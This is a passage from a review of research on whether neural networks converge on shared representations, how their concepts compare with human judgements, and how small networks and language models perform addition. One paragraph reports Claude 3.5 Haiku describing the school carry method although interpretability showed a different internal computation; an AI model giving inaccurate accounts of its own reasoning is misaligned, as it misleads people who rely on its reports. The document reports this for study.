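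A larger set could lower the score for any two networks, because more items compete to be each item's nearest neighbours. Pairs of networks that process the same kind of input control for this, because they face the same crowding but don't have to match pictures to words. Their scores fell much less. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 with one neighbour, and two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. Networks from the same family may agree because they share a training recipe, so the most informative control pairs DINOv2 with the image half of CLIP, a model trained on matched pictures and captions. These two agreed less than the same-family pairs, but their scores were still far more stable than those of the image–text pairs. Scores for same-modality pairs fell by no more than half, while the image–text score with one neighbour fell about fiftyfold over the same range.

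Captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and this may also explain the result, since the control does not rule it out. Koepke and colleagues therefore had a language model write descriptions of about 500 words for a million images. The longer descriptions raised scores overall, but scores still fell as the set of images grew. In a separate test on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, lengthening the descriptions helped only up to 100 to 250 words. Missing information is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, although even 500 words can't record everything in a photograph.

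Image and language models do share coarse structure. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of neighbours for each item, roughly ten out of 1,024 or 10,000 out of a million, the score stayed about the same however large the set was. Both networks place a car among vehicles, but they differ in which other cars they place closest to it. On ImageNet, agreement between the two networks' rankings of distances peaked at 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three main directions of variation in each network, and fell to 0.55 when they included all the others. Networks of the same kind matched on these extra directions, so the directions weren't noise.

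The trend for better language models to match DINOv2 more closely is also coarse. With a million items, better models still matched DINOv2 more closely on which 1% of items were nearest to a given item, but not on which ten were nearest. When Koepke and colleagues ranked newer language models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the original trend did not continue. It partly continued when they ranked the models by text prediction or common sense.

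### What counts as local?

Both groups studied agreement on each item's ten nearest neighbours among roughly a thousand items. Gröger and colleagues call this agreement fine-grained and local, while Koepke and colleagues call it coarse. They disagree partly over wording, because Gröger and colleagues use "local" to refer to which items are closest, as opposed to distances or the layout of the whole space. Koepke and colleagues focus on how similar the neighbours are. They regard the local agreement that survives calibration and the global agreement that disappears as two views of the same coarse overlap.

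Koepke and colleagues seem to have the better case on this point. Calibration can show that a match is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't make the neighbours in a sparse collection any closer. The Aristotelian hypothesis may be correct about broad neighbourhoods, but the larger collections count against it if "local" is meant to include small differences within a category.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to the contrast between local and global. The neighbour score depends only on which items are related, whereas CKA also depends on how strongly they are related, so switching between them changes both the scale and whether strength counts. They built a global measure that compares which links appear in each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items,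 but ignores the links' lengths. In the toy example, the image model's tree runs wolf–husky–sledge–cat–lorry and the language model's runs wolf–husky–cat–sledge–lorry. They share two links out of four, wolf–husky and cat–sledge.

Agreement on these trees remained after calibration in all 204 pairs of models and generally rose with model size. You et al. then required the shared links to have similar lengths. At a moderate setting, a link whose length differed by 10% between the networks counted for 39% of a full match. Average agreement dropped to 35% of its original level for trees and 39% for neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on relations at both scales, but much less on distances.

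### Putting the tests in order

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, try to reconcile these results by arranging the tests in a lattice, a partial ordering by strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first must also pass the second. Networks with identical distances between items also have the same ranking of those distances, and networks with the same ranking have the same nearest neighbours and the same spanning tree. None of these implications holds in reverse, and neither the neighbours nor the tree determines the other.

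The Platonic hypothesis claims the strongest kind of agreement in this lattice, that networks agree on all distances between inputs. Its main evidence is that they agree on which inputs are neighbours, which is one of the weaker kinds. Two networks can pass the weaker test and still fail the stronger one.

The lattice also weakens the argument from spanning trees. The tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and in Shi and colleagues' measurements, these links made up about 88% of the tree links that image and language models shared. A high tree score therefore mostly reflects agreement on single nearest neighbours. Agreement on the remaining links was above chance in nearly every pair of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that it grew with model size.

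They also repeated the enlargement test on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. As the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the median image–text score with ten neighbours fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Their fitted trends imply that doubling the set cuts the score by about a third for image–text pairs, by 14% for pairs of image models and by less than 1% for copies of one language model trained from different random starts. For unrelated networks, doubling the set would halve the score. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop at least partly to a change of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger set span a shorter distance. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' account. The change of scale makes the test stricter, but image–text pairs still do much worse on it than the controls.

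Shi and colleagues' most important criticism concerns calibration. The threshold for CKA depends mainly on the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair that agrees most. Suppose a small network has a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger one has 0.45 and 0.35. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.25 to 0.15. Something like this happened in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, where calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, though in the Pythia family the correlation barely changed. When the researchers fixed the layers in advance and prepared the embeddings as Huh and colleagues had, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of four families.

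It is still unclear whether global similarity grows with ability, and the evidence on either side is fragile. The LLaMA-1 result rests on three model sizes, and in another model family, normalising the embeddings differently reversed the trend.

Shi and colleagues prove that, in a small mathematical model, two networks trained on the same data with different objectives rank the similarities between items in the same order and differ only in the spacing. The image and language models they tested also differ in the order. Allowing any order-preserving stretch explained at most about an additional 0.1% of the mismatch in distances, beyond what a simple rescaling and shift explained.

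### Agreement among networks is not agreement with people

Even perfect agreement between networks would not show that they use human concepts. If every image model relied on snow as the wolf detector did, each image would have very similar nearest neighbours in all of them, and the models would all make the same mistakes. Koepke and colleagues say that one would expect image and language models to agree broadly because their internet data overlaps. People took the photographs in that data, chose which to publish and wrote the captions, so the data could teach networks human categories, but it could equally teach them regularities in photographs that no person uses.

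*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection. Networks might share a statistical model of their data without recovering the structure of reality, and some of the measured alignment might come from spurious correlations. Without an independent account of what a representation is about, matching patterns can't show that two networks represent the same thing.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could push networks towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks. A specialised system, such as a predictor of protein structure, might do better with shortcuts or with representations that have little to do with the rest of reality. The hypothesis therefore gives little reason to expect human concepts in specialised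 systems, where other concepts might be most useful.

Disagreement between networks doesn't show that their concepts are non-human, either. A person might well group photographs of cars by pose and their captions by make. An image model and a language model could therefore disagree about a car's neighbours while both match human judgements. Neighbour scores compare networks only with one another, so they can't distinguish this case from one in which neither model matches human judgements.

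## How closely do machine concepts match human ones?

Researchers test whether a network groups things as people do by comparing it with human judgements about the same things. Psychologists have collected such judgements since the 1970s by asking people to sort items into categories, rate how typical they are and say which ones are alike. Language models match people fairly well on broad categories, but less well on finer judgements and on anything to do with the body. In vision and hearing, the match can disappear entirely on artificial inputs.

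### Categories and typicality

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with people on 1,049 items in 34 categories. The items come from three classic studies, two by Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, in which people rated how typical each item was of its category. An orange, for instance, is a much more typical fruit than a squash.

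To see which categories a model forms, Shani and colleagues grouped its embeddings of the items with a standard procedure called *k-means*. It places *k* centres among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. They set *k* to the number of human categories and scored how well the clusters matched those categories, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The best layer of each model scored about 0.55 on average. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million adjustable weights, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times larger.

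The first version of the study, from May 2025, used only input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that a model looks up for each word before processing it. That was a weak test because the model does most of its processing in later layers. The version for the 2026 ICLR conference added embeddings from every hidden layer, with each word placed in a short sentence ("This is a robin"). The average match was about 0.45 for input embeddings and 0.55 for the best layers, so the finding about broad categories still held.

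The figure of 0.45 is hard to reconcile with an appendix table of input-embedding scores for each dataset, in which no score is above 0.3 and several large models score close to zero. The table also contains negative values for a measure that can't be negative, so its columns may be mislabelled, but no relabelling would raise the scores to 0.45. The result for the best layers doesn't depend on this table, although choosing the best layer for each model inflates that result somewhat.

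The models did worse on typicality. If a model treated robins as more typical birds than penguins, one might expect its embedding of *robin* to be closer to its embedding of *bird*. Shani and colleagues correlated this closeness with the human ratings. For most models the correlation was below 0.2, where 1 would mean the same ranking. BERT-large reached 0.38 on one dataset. Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013, scored between 0.35 and 0.44, better than nearly all the newer models. The layers that separated categories best were usually worse at typicality than the input embeddings.

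This test may underrate the models. The word *bird* appears in different sentences from *robin*, so its embedding needn't be in the middle of the embeddings for kinds of birds. A model could also store typicality in some other form and answer questions about it correctly. The low correlations are therefore evidence against only one simple way of representing typicality.

### Are human concepts less compressed?

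Shani and colleagues also drew a bolder conclusion, that language models compress concepts aggressively while people keep "inefficient" detail that helps them to reason flexibly. They base this on a score, *L*, for any way of dividing items into groups:

*L* = complexity + β × distortion

Lower is better. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. Complexity is how much the group label tells someone about which item it is, measured in bits. If *n* items fall into groups of sizes *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on,

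complexity = log₂ *n* − (1/*n*) × Σ *n*ᵢ log₂ *n*ᵢ

The weight β sets how much distortion matters relative to complexity, and the main comparison uses β = 1.

Identifying one of eight items takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the items are split into two groups of four, the label leaves four possibilities, or 2 bits, so the complexity is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. With groups of six and two, the average uncertainty left is (6 × log₂ 6 + 2 × log₂ 2) / 8, or about 2.19 bits, so the complexity is about 0.81 bits. The uneven split is simpler because most items are in the larger group, where the label rules out only two of the eight. Putting all eight items in one group reduces the complexity to zero but causes a lot of distortion. Giving each item its own group removes the distortion but raises the complexity to 3 bits, so a good set of concepts has to balance the two.

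The models' clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters that Shani and colleagues tried. But the researchers measured distortion in each model's own embedding space, which gave the clusters an advantage over the human categories, because k-means searches for the grouping with the least distortion in that space.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that four animals lie along a line in a model's embedding space, and in a different order in the space that represents how similar a person finds them:

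| Animal | Position for the model | Position for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0 | 0 |
| Flying fish | 1 | 4 |
| Penguin | 4 | 1 |
| Trout | 5 | 5 |

In the model's space, k-means with two clusters would put the robin with the flying fish and the penguin with the trout. Each animal is then 0.5 from its group's centre, so the distortion is 0.25. The human categories, birds and fish, put every animal 2 away from its centre, for a distortion of 4. Both groupings have a complexity of 1 bit, so the model's clusters score 1.25 and the human categories score 5. In the person's space the scores are reversed, so which grouping is more compressed depends on the space used to measure it.

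The design doesn't guarantee the whole result, because k-means ignores complexity and human categories could in principle do better on that part of the measure. But much of the models' advantage probably arises because human categories aren't the tightest clusters in a model's space, which the category test had already shown. Another problem is that the balance between distortion and complexity depends on the scale of the embeddings, since doubling the length of every embedding quadruples the distortion without changing the complexity. Shani and colleagues describe their measures as one lens among many, not as a direct measure of human abstraction.

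Another study of compression reaches a seemingly different result about performance. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, treat a language model's internal activity as a summary of the text so far, which the model uses to predict the text that follows. They estimate how much information the activity carries about each, and divide the second amount by the first. A ratio of 1 would mean that every bit the model keeps about the earlier text also helps with prediction. (The estimates use at most four tokens of context, where a token is a word or part of one, because longer sequences are too rare to count reliably.)

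Across 47 models, this ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. The score *L* had no significant correlation with a standard knowledge test in the 13 models for which Shani and colleagues checked it. The two results are compatible because *L* measures how tightly a list of nouns clusters, whereas Conklin and colleagues measure what a model keeps about its text. A model could discard useless details of a sentence very well without representing robins and sparrows as especially similar. Conklin and colleagues also found that it matters which information survives compression. Performance correlated more strongly, at 0.76, with how much information a model's activity carried about which of two answers people preferred.

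Neither study establishes that human concepts are inefficient, and there is evidence that they are efficient, at least for colour words. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, note that human category systems come close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. They also gave language models random systems of artificial colour names, which could change as they were passed through many rounds of learning. The systems became more efficient, as they do in similar experiments with people. Only Gemini 2.0, the model best at learning from examples in its prompt, reproduced the wide range of efficient systems found in human languages, while other leading models settled on simple, less detailed ones. So some models may tend to oversimplify, but poor human compression isn't the better explanation for how their concepts differ from ours.

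### The odd one out

A fairer comparison would start from a map of how similar people find different objects. Psychologists can build one by showing people three objects at a time and asking which is the odd one out. Each choice also identifies the two that belong together, which can depend on the third object. *Tomato* and *milk* go together if the third object is *table*, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is *wine*, because milk and wine are both drinks. The example comes from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which introduced a large collection of these choices. The collection now contains 4.7 million choices by about 12,000 people, covering 1,854 objects.

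From these choices, a computer can learn an embedding of each object as a short list of numbers that are zero or positive. Each number says how strongly the object has some property. The similarity *s* of two objects is the dot product of their lists, and the probability that people pair objects *i* and *j* when the third is *k* is

P(*i* and *j* together) = e^*s*(*i*,*j*) / (e^*s*(*i*,*j*) + e^*s*(*i*,*k*) + e^*s*(*j*,*k*))

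Suppose objects have only two properties, food and drink, and that tomato is (1, 0), milk (1, 1), wine (1, 1) and table (0, 0). When the three objects are tomato, milk and table, tomato and milk have similarity 1 and the other two pairs have 0, so people should pair tomato with milk about 58% of the time. When wine replaces table, milk and wine have similarity 2 and the other two pairs have 1, so people should pair milk with wine about 58% of the time. The third object changes which pair people are most likely to choose, even though the properties of tomato and milk stay the same.

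Most of the properties that emerge from the human choices are easy to name. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66, including "food-related", "animal-related" and "valuable or precious", and aspects of appearance such as "red" and "long or thin".

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Changde Du and colleagues gave the same task to ChatGPT-3.5 and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. They derived 66 properties from each model's choices. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, most of these properties were easy to interpret, and the maps based on them closely matched the human one. The maps also matched activity in regions of the human brain that respond strongly to faces and to places. This is good evidence that models trained mainly to predict human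 text can reproduce much of the way people organise everyday objects.

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), representations taken from a language model still fell short of the best possible accuracy in predicting which of three items people would choose as the odd one out. Because people often disagree about these choices, the best possible accuracy is about 68%, compared with 33% for guessing. The mismatch was greatest for visual properties, which might be expected of a system that learned from text.

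An image classifier's concepts tend to be more about appearance than people's are. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) studied VGG-16, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. They computed its odd-one-out choices for 20 million triplets of objects and derived 70 properties from them. The same method gave 68 properties for people. The network's similarities between objects had a moderate correlation of 0.55 with people's. Raters who didn't know which properties came from which source judged the human ones to be mainly about meaning, such as being food, and many more of the network's to be about appearance or a mixture of both. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, whose training included captions.

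Even properties that seemed to match human ones often turned out to be different. One of the network's properties could naturally be called "animal" because it was strong for many pictures of animals, but it was weak for some animals and strong for cages and mesh. A "string" property was also strong for some things that weren't string, perhaps because they were thin and curved. Like the wolf-and-snow classifier, these properties have displaced boundaries. Mahner and colleagues had first checked the network's properties with standard interpretability methods, such as highlighting the important parts of an image and generating new images that scored highly. The results seemed to confirm the human labels, and the mismatch showed up only when the network was compared directly with people.

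Mahner and colleagues also deleted one property at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. People and VGG-16 often picked the same odd one out, but people relied on meaning and the network on appearance. Agreement about the answer is therefore weak evidence of a shared concept. However, people may also rely mainly on appearance when they recognise an object at a glance, and turn to meaning only when asked to compare things. If so, VGG-16 might resemble human vision more than human judgement.

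### Which models are most human-like?

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) looked for features that make a language model's concepts more human-like. They gave each of 77 openly available models 35,000 questions about 128 of the objects, asking which of two was more similar to a third. They built a map of the objects from each model's answers, then rotated, shifted and rescaled it to fit the human map as closely as possible. Each model's score was the share of the variation in the human map that its fitted map explained.

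Instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a good fit. Models with wider layers also did better. Larger models tended to be more human-like, but size didn't predict much once the analysis accounted for the other features. GPT-5.4 far outperforms most of the 77 models on benchmarks, but its map was less human-like than some of theirs. FastText, a simple set of word vectors, did surprisingly well. This agrees with Shani and colleagues' results for Word2Vec and suggests that much of the human map can be learned just from which words occur near each other.

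Instruction tuning may predict a better fit because it changes a model's concepts, or just because it makes the model better at answering the question. A model that has never learned to follow requests will give more erratic or irrelevant answers, which would add noise to its map even if its concepts matched human ones exactly. Studdiford and colleagues found that instruction tuning also predicted a better fit on a separate set of 213 emotion words, but either explanation could account for that. Comparing the models' internal activity before and after tuning would be a better test. The evidence is also only correlational, because nobody trained otherwise identical models with and without each feature.

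### What text leaves out

Most language models have processed many descriptions of smelling a flower or kicking a ball, but have never done either. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how far descriptions can replace experience. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words that more than 4,000 people had already rated under the same instructions. Some questions concerned general or emotional qualities, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture. Others concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or actions with parts of the body, such as the torso.

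For each quality, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. Across the four models, they found no sign of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons for the seven general qualities, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. GPT-4 did best, matching people on all seven general qualities, four of six senses and two of five kinds of action.

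A model could match people on each quality but still relate words to one another differently. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is more like noodles once we also consider taste and appearance. Xu and colleagues therefore compared the distances between words across all the qualities in each group. The general qualities again matched best. The match for actions was much worse in both OpenAI's and Google's models. For the senses, it was only slightly worse in OpenAI's models but much worse in Google's.

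Xu and colleagues found that the models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on qualities related to vision. This seems to conflict with Studdiford and colleagues, who found that image training gave no benefit and predicted a slightly worse fit after they accounted for other features. But their sample contained few such models, and they tested the overall similarity of named objects, where a gain on visual qualities could easily go undetected. Xu and colleagues' result is more specific and more plausible, though they too compared models that differ in more than their exposure to images.

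Xu and colleagues point out that people born blind can develop colour concepts similar to those of sighted people, so it may be possible to learn some sensory concepts from language, although blind people also have bodies and other senses to draw on. At least some of the instructions asked the models how *human beings* would rate a word, so good performance might only mean that a model can predict what people tend to say. Poor performance is more informative, because the models failed to predict human ratings even when asked to.

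Machine and human concepts also differ for abstract ideas. Some psychologists argue that people understand concepts such as *justice* partly through bodily sensations, feelings and social situations. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) took two experiments in which people listed the properties of concepts and repeated them with 21 language models. It found a large and consistent gap between people and models in how they connected abstract concepts to such experience. However, sparse autoencoders found features inside two Gemma 3 models that relate to sensation and action, internal states and social life. The models may therefore contain some of the relevant information but use it differently from people when describing abstract concepts.

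### Different inputs, identical responses

All these tests use ordinary words or photographs. Another approach is to look for differences that a network ignores. In colour vision, *metamers* are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look identical because each of the eye's three kinds of colour receptor responds to them in the same way. This is why a screen can show yellow without emitting yellow light. A network can also have metamers, which are different inputs that it responds to in the same way, but people may be able to tell them apart.

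Jenelle Feather and colleagues tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They recorded the activity that a natural image, such as a photograph of a dog, produced in one layer of a network. Then they gradually adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced nearly the same activity in that layer. If the network also classified both images alike, they asked people what the new image showed. They did the same with recordings of speech.

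People could often recognise metamers made from a network's early layers. Those from late layers were frequently unrecognisable, and many looked or sounded like noise. A network learning to recognise dogs has to ignore some differences, such as where the dog is in the picture, and people ignore those too. But the metamers showed that the networks had also learned to ignore many differences that people can't ignore.

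Other networks also often failed to recognise these metamers. This counts somewhat against the idea that networks are converging on one representation, but it doesn't contradict the measurements behind that idea, which used natural photographs. As with "wolf" and "animal on snow", training does little to make networks respond alike to images it never includes. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network rather than part of a shared machine alternative to human vision.

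Feather and colleagues narrowed the gap with adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images altered slightly to make it fail. People recognised the resulting metamers more easily, but the gap didn't close. A network's ability to predict brain activity was a poor guide to whether people would recognise its metamers, so a network can score high on similarity to the brain and still differ greatly from human perception.

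The result also depends on how researchers make the images. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (Vedant Nanda and colleagues, 2023) showed that adding one kind of extra term to the search could make any of the networks it tested look very unlike people. This helped to explain why earlier studies had disagreed. A network has a huge number of metamers for each photograph, and different searches find different ones. An unrecognisable metamer proves that the network ignores something people notice, but the share of metamers that people recognise depends partly on the search. *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions* (Feather and others, 2025) takes a complementary approach, looking for small changes to an image that strongly affect some networks but barely affect others. These changes can distinguish networks that seem similar on ordinary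 tests.

### Retraining on human judgements

If the mismatch comes from training, different training might reduce it. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues tried this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025). They argue that people organise things at several levels at once. A poodle and a beagle are different breeds, but both are dogs and both are animals, which makes them more like a lizard than a lorry. Vision networks tend to miss some of these levels, especially the broad ones. A network might represent a photograph of an animal and one of a vehicle as similar because they share a background or texture.

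The human data covers too few images to retrain a large network on directly, because the network would memorise them. So the researchers first made a teacher by adding a small adjustable part to an existing vision model and fitting only that part to the human odd-one-out choices. The teacher then made millions of similar choices about roughly a million other images, more than people could have judged. Finally, the researchers trained several other vision networks to reproduce the teacher's similarities between images.

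The retrained networks agreed with people more often on a range of similarity tests, including a new set of human judgements covering broad differences between categories, fine differences within a category, and the boundaries between categories. Agreement improved most clearly on the broad comparisons, where the original networks had been weakest. The retrained networks' uncertainty also became more human-like, tending to be higher for triplets that people found hard. They also performed better on several ordinary machine-learning tasks, including learning a new category from few examples and classifying images unlike the training data. Whether being more human-like causes such improvements is a separate question.

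If the teacher wrongly predicts what people would say about an unfamiliar image, the other networks learn its mistake as if it were human judgement. But the improvement on new human judgements is encouraging, because the teacher wasn't trained on them. It means that a network's architecture doesn't fix how far it departs from human similarity, and that a modest amount of human data can change how it organises a much larger set of images. However, the judgements were about photographs, so closer agreement on them may not make a network's metamers easier for people to recognise.

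## Do networks reach right answers by methods people would recognise?

A network could sort and compare things as people do and still reach its answers in a different way. Arithmetic is a better place to look for such differences than similarity judgements, because its answers are beyond dispute and schools teach a standard method, whereas nobody knows exactly how people judge similarity. Researchers have worked out in some detail how several networks add, and the method is often very different from the one taught in school.

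### Adding on a circle

The best-understood case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 7 + 8 is 3 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. After being trained on 30% of the possible pairs, it added nearly all the others correctly. The researchers then worked out its method from its weights and activity.

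The network turns each number into an angle. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240. They add up to 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, so the result lands on 3 o'clock without a separate step for wrapping round.

Inside the network, each angle takes the form of a cosine and a sine. The network combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

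cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 210 and 240 degrees, these give 0 and 1, the cosine and sine of 90 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1. Its neighbours score 0.87 on a 12-hour clock, but they would score 0.998 on a dial with 113 numbers, where a little noise could easily make a wrong answer score highest.

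The network avoids this problem by using several clocks whose hands turn at different speeds. Suppose a second clock's hand moves 150 degrees per hour instead of 30. This clock also gives 3 o'clock a score of 1, but it gives 2 and 4 o'clock −0.87. Adding the two clocks' scores gives 3 o'clock a total of 2 and every other hour at most 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five speeds.

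Removing those five speeds from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. This is strong evidence that the network uses the clocks. Nobody adds this way on paper, but anyone who can read a clock can follow the method, so an unfamiliar computation can still be understandable to people.

### One method or several?

Other networks do the same task a little differently. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes two methods that Zhong and colleagues had named Clock and Pizza in 2023. Clock is the method above. A Pizza network treats the two numbers as arrows from the centre of the dial and adds them. For 7 and 8, the resulting arrow points halfway between them, at 225 degrees, and a later step doubles the angle to 450.

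The method a network learns can depend on its training settings, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the speeds a network uses to its random starting weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single, more abstract algorithm covers all the variants. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures also relies on the same trigonometry. Whether these networks share a method therefore depends on how much detail the description of the method includes.

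Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) offer a more exact criterion in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. A network implements an algorithm if its activity can be translated into the algorithm's variables and the translation still holds when someone changes that activity. Suppose a network is adding 7 and 8 on a 12-hour clock, and a researcher replaces its angle for 7 with its angle for 5. If the network uses the clock method, it should now answer 1, because 5 + 8 is 13, which is 1 on the clock. The criterion needs some limit on which translations count, because with contrived enough translations the same network could qualify as implementing many different algorithms.

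The choice of translation can also make an orderly method look disorderly. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use waves of every frequency at once, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this appearance came from analysing multiplication with a tool suited to addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which equals 5 modulo 7, as does 12. The networks do much the same thing, adding the exponents on a circle. People used a similar method when they multiplied by adding logarithms with printed tables and slide rules.

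In a harder test, a network receives two ways of shuffling five cards and has to output the single shuffle with the same effect as doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) argued that networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that networks instead sort shuffles into classes, such as all those that move the first card to third place.

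Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both accounts were right about individual neurons but left out how the neurons work together. Each shuffle of four cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron whose corners represent the cards. They found such a tetrahedron in the weights of a network trained on shuffles of four cards, and five evenly spaced points in four dimensions in networks trained on shuffles of five.

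They tested this explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from it. If the idealised network scores the right answer 3 points above any other, and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 2, the real network must also be right. For 45 of 100 networks, this method proved an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. For roughly half it proved nothing, and many of those networks did not fit the explanation. The sorting account gave no useful guarantee for any of the 100.

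That account had seemed to survive a series of interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network they knew the account couldn't describe, and the results again seemed to support it. Failing such a test can refute an explanation, but passing is weaker evidence for it. About half of these small networks remain only partly understood, even though all were trained on a task with a complete mathematical description.

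### How language models add

Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three mid-sized models that added two numbers below 100 with 77% to 98% accuracy. All three represent numbers along the kind of spiral described earlier, which combines a straight line that tracks a number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100.

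The circle of 10 represents the last digit. On it, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. The decimal notation people use is similar, since its units column also starts again after every ten.

To test whether the models use the spiral, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave one of them, GPT-J, a sum with its first number changed. They then replaced the model's activity for that number with the spiral's prediction for the original number. This raised the model's score for the original answer by 7.2 points. Copying in the real activity for the original number raised it by 8.3 points, while using a polynomial curve with as many terms as the spiral raised it by only 3.1. Erasing the spiral harmed the model's performance about as much as erasing all the activity for the number.

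GPT-J's middle layers copy the two spirals to the end of the prompt and build a new spiral for the sum, which the later layers turn into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the small networks, but they couldn't isolate that step. The spiral had less influence on the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. In three of five other tasks, including division, a general-purpose summary of GPT-J's activity captured more of what affected the answer than the spiral did. These models seem to use the spiral to add, but they probably use other methods too.

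In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two paths working in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, roughly 92. The other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Combining the two gives 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be rough, because anything between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer.

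When someone asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the one, then add the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't what the researchers saw inside the model. Claude probably learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, and separately learned to add by getting sums right, so the mismatch needn't involve any intent to deceive. Anthropic compares this limit on what a model can report to a similar limit in humans, since even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. A person might well estimate a sum, check the last digit and then tell a teacher that they carried the one.

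A network's method matters even when its answers are nearly always right, because the method determines where it goes wrong. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) recounts how Quirke and Barez analysed a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers. It failed on sums such as 77778 + 22222, in which a carry in one column causes a carry in the next, and so on across the sum. Such sums are rare, so an accuracy test on randomly chosen sums could easily miss the problem, but someone who knew the method could look for it.

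### The same picture from different networks

Claude's two paths fit together neatly, but a network could also get everything right with a patchwork of special cases. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that this is common. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, for example by counting bricks in one way and apples in another. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background. Their *fractured entangled representation hypothesis* holds that ordinary training towards a fixed goal tends to produce both faults, rather than the ideal of a single, separate mechanism for each concept.

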